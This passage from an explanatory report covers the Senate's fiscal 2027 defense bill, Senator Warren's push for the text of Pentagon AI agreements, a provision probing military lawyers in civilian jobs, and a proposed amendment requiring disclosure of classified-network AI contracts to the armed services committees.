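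Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Reed announced on June 16 that they had filed the Senate's version for fiscal 2027. In early December, it was unclear whether the two chambers had agreed on a final text or what it would say about AI. If they do not finish before the current Congress ends, the Democratic majorities will write the next version.

Warren won bipartisan support for one provision in the Senate bill. Novelly (2026), in *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed under NDAA*, reported that the provision would require an inquiry into the Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs. It does not mention her AI questions but is relevant to them, because military lawyers cannot review a strike or a surveillance plan while working elsewhere.

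None of these measures would give Warren the text of the agreements, which was her first request. Congress could add a short amendment to the defense act requiring the Pentagon to give the armed services committees every contract for AI on classified networks, including classified annexes and later changes. This would not restrict any military operation or give a supplier a veto, so Michael's objections to Anthropic's limits would not apply to it.
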